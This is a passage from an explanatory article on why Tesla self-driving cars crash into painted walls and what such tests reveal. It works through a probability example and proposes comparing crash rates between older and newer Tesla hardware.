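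But the reasons varied. The software in 2016 had learned to recognize only the rear ends of vehicles, the car in Mountain View followed the wrong lane markings, and in fog the camera gets too little light. A painted wall gives the camera a clear but misleading image, and a carmaker could fix that error without fixing the others.

A crash into a painted wall also reveals less about a car's ordinary driving, and should worry its owner less, when the picture is more convincing. As an invented example, suppose half of all systems are generally weak at detecting solid obstacles, and a very convincing picture fools 90 per cent of the weak systems and 60 per cent of the sound ones. A crash then raises the probability that the car has a weak system only from 50 to 60 per cent. If the wall is plain grey instead, and 50 per cent of the weak systems and 1 per cent of the sound ones hit it, a crash raises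 that probability to 98 per cent.

By this reasoning, the simulated models' failure at a plain brick wall is more worrying than their failure at the photographs. Nobody has published an equivalent test of a Tesla at a plain wall.

Tesla could use data it already has to test the view that hitting the wall reveals a general weakness. In Kyle Paul's tests, a Model Y with Hardware 3 hit the wall, while the cars with Hardware 4, including a Cybertruck, stopped. If that view is right, cars with the older hardware and software should also hit more stopped vehicles and barriers per mile driven on FSD, on the same kinds of road and in the same weather. If both groups hit them at similar rates, the improvements that let the newer cars stop at the wall have made little difference to their owners' safety.

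Until someone publishes that comparison, fog, glare and unlit roads are a better use of testers' time. Cars drive in these conditions every day, crash records include real failures in all three, and for darkness the track results are consistent with the crash statistics.
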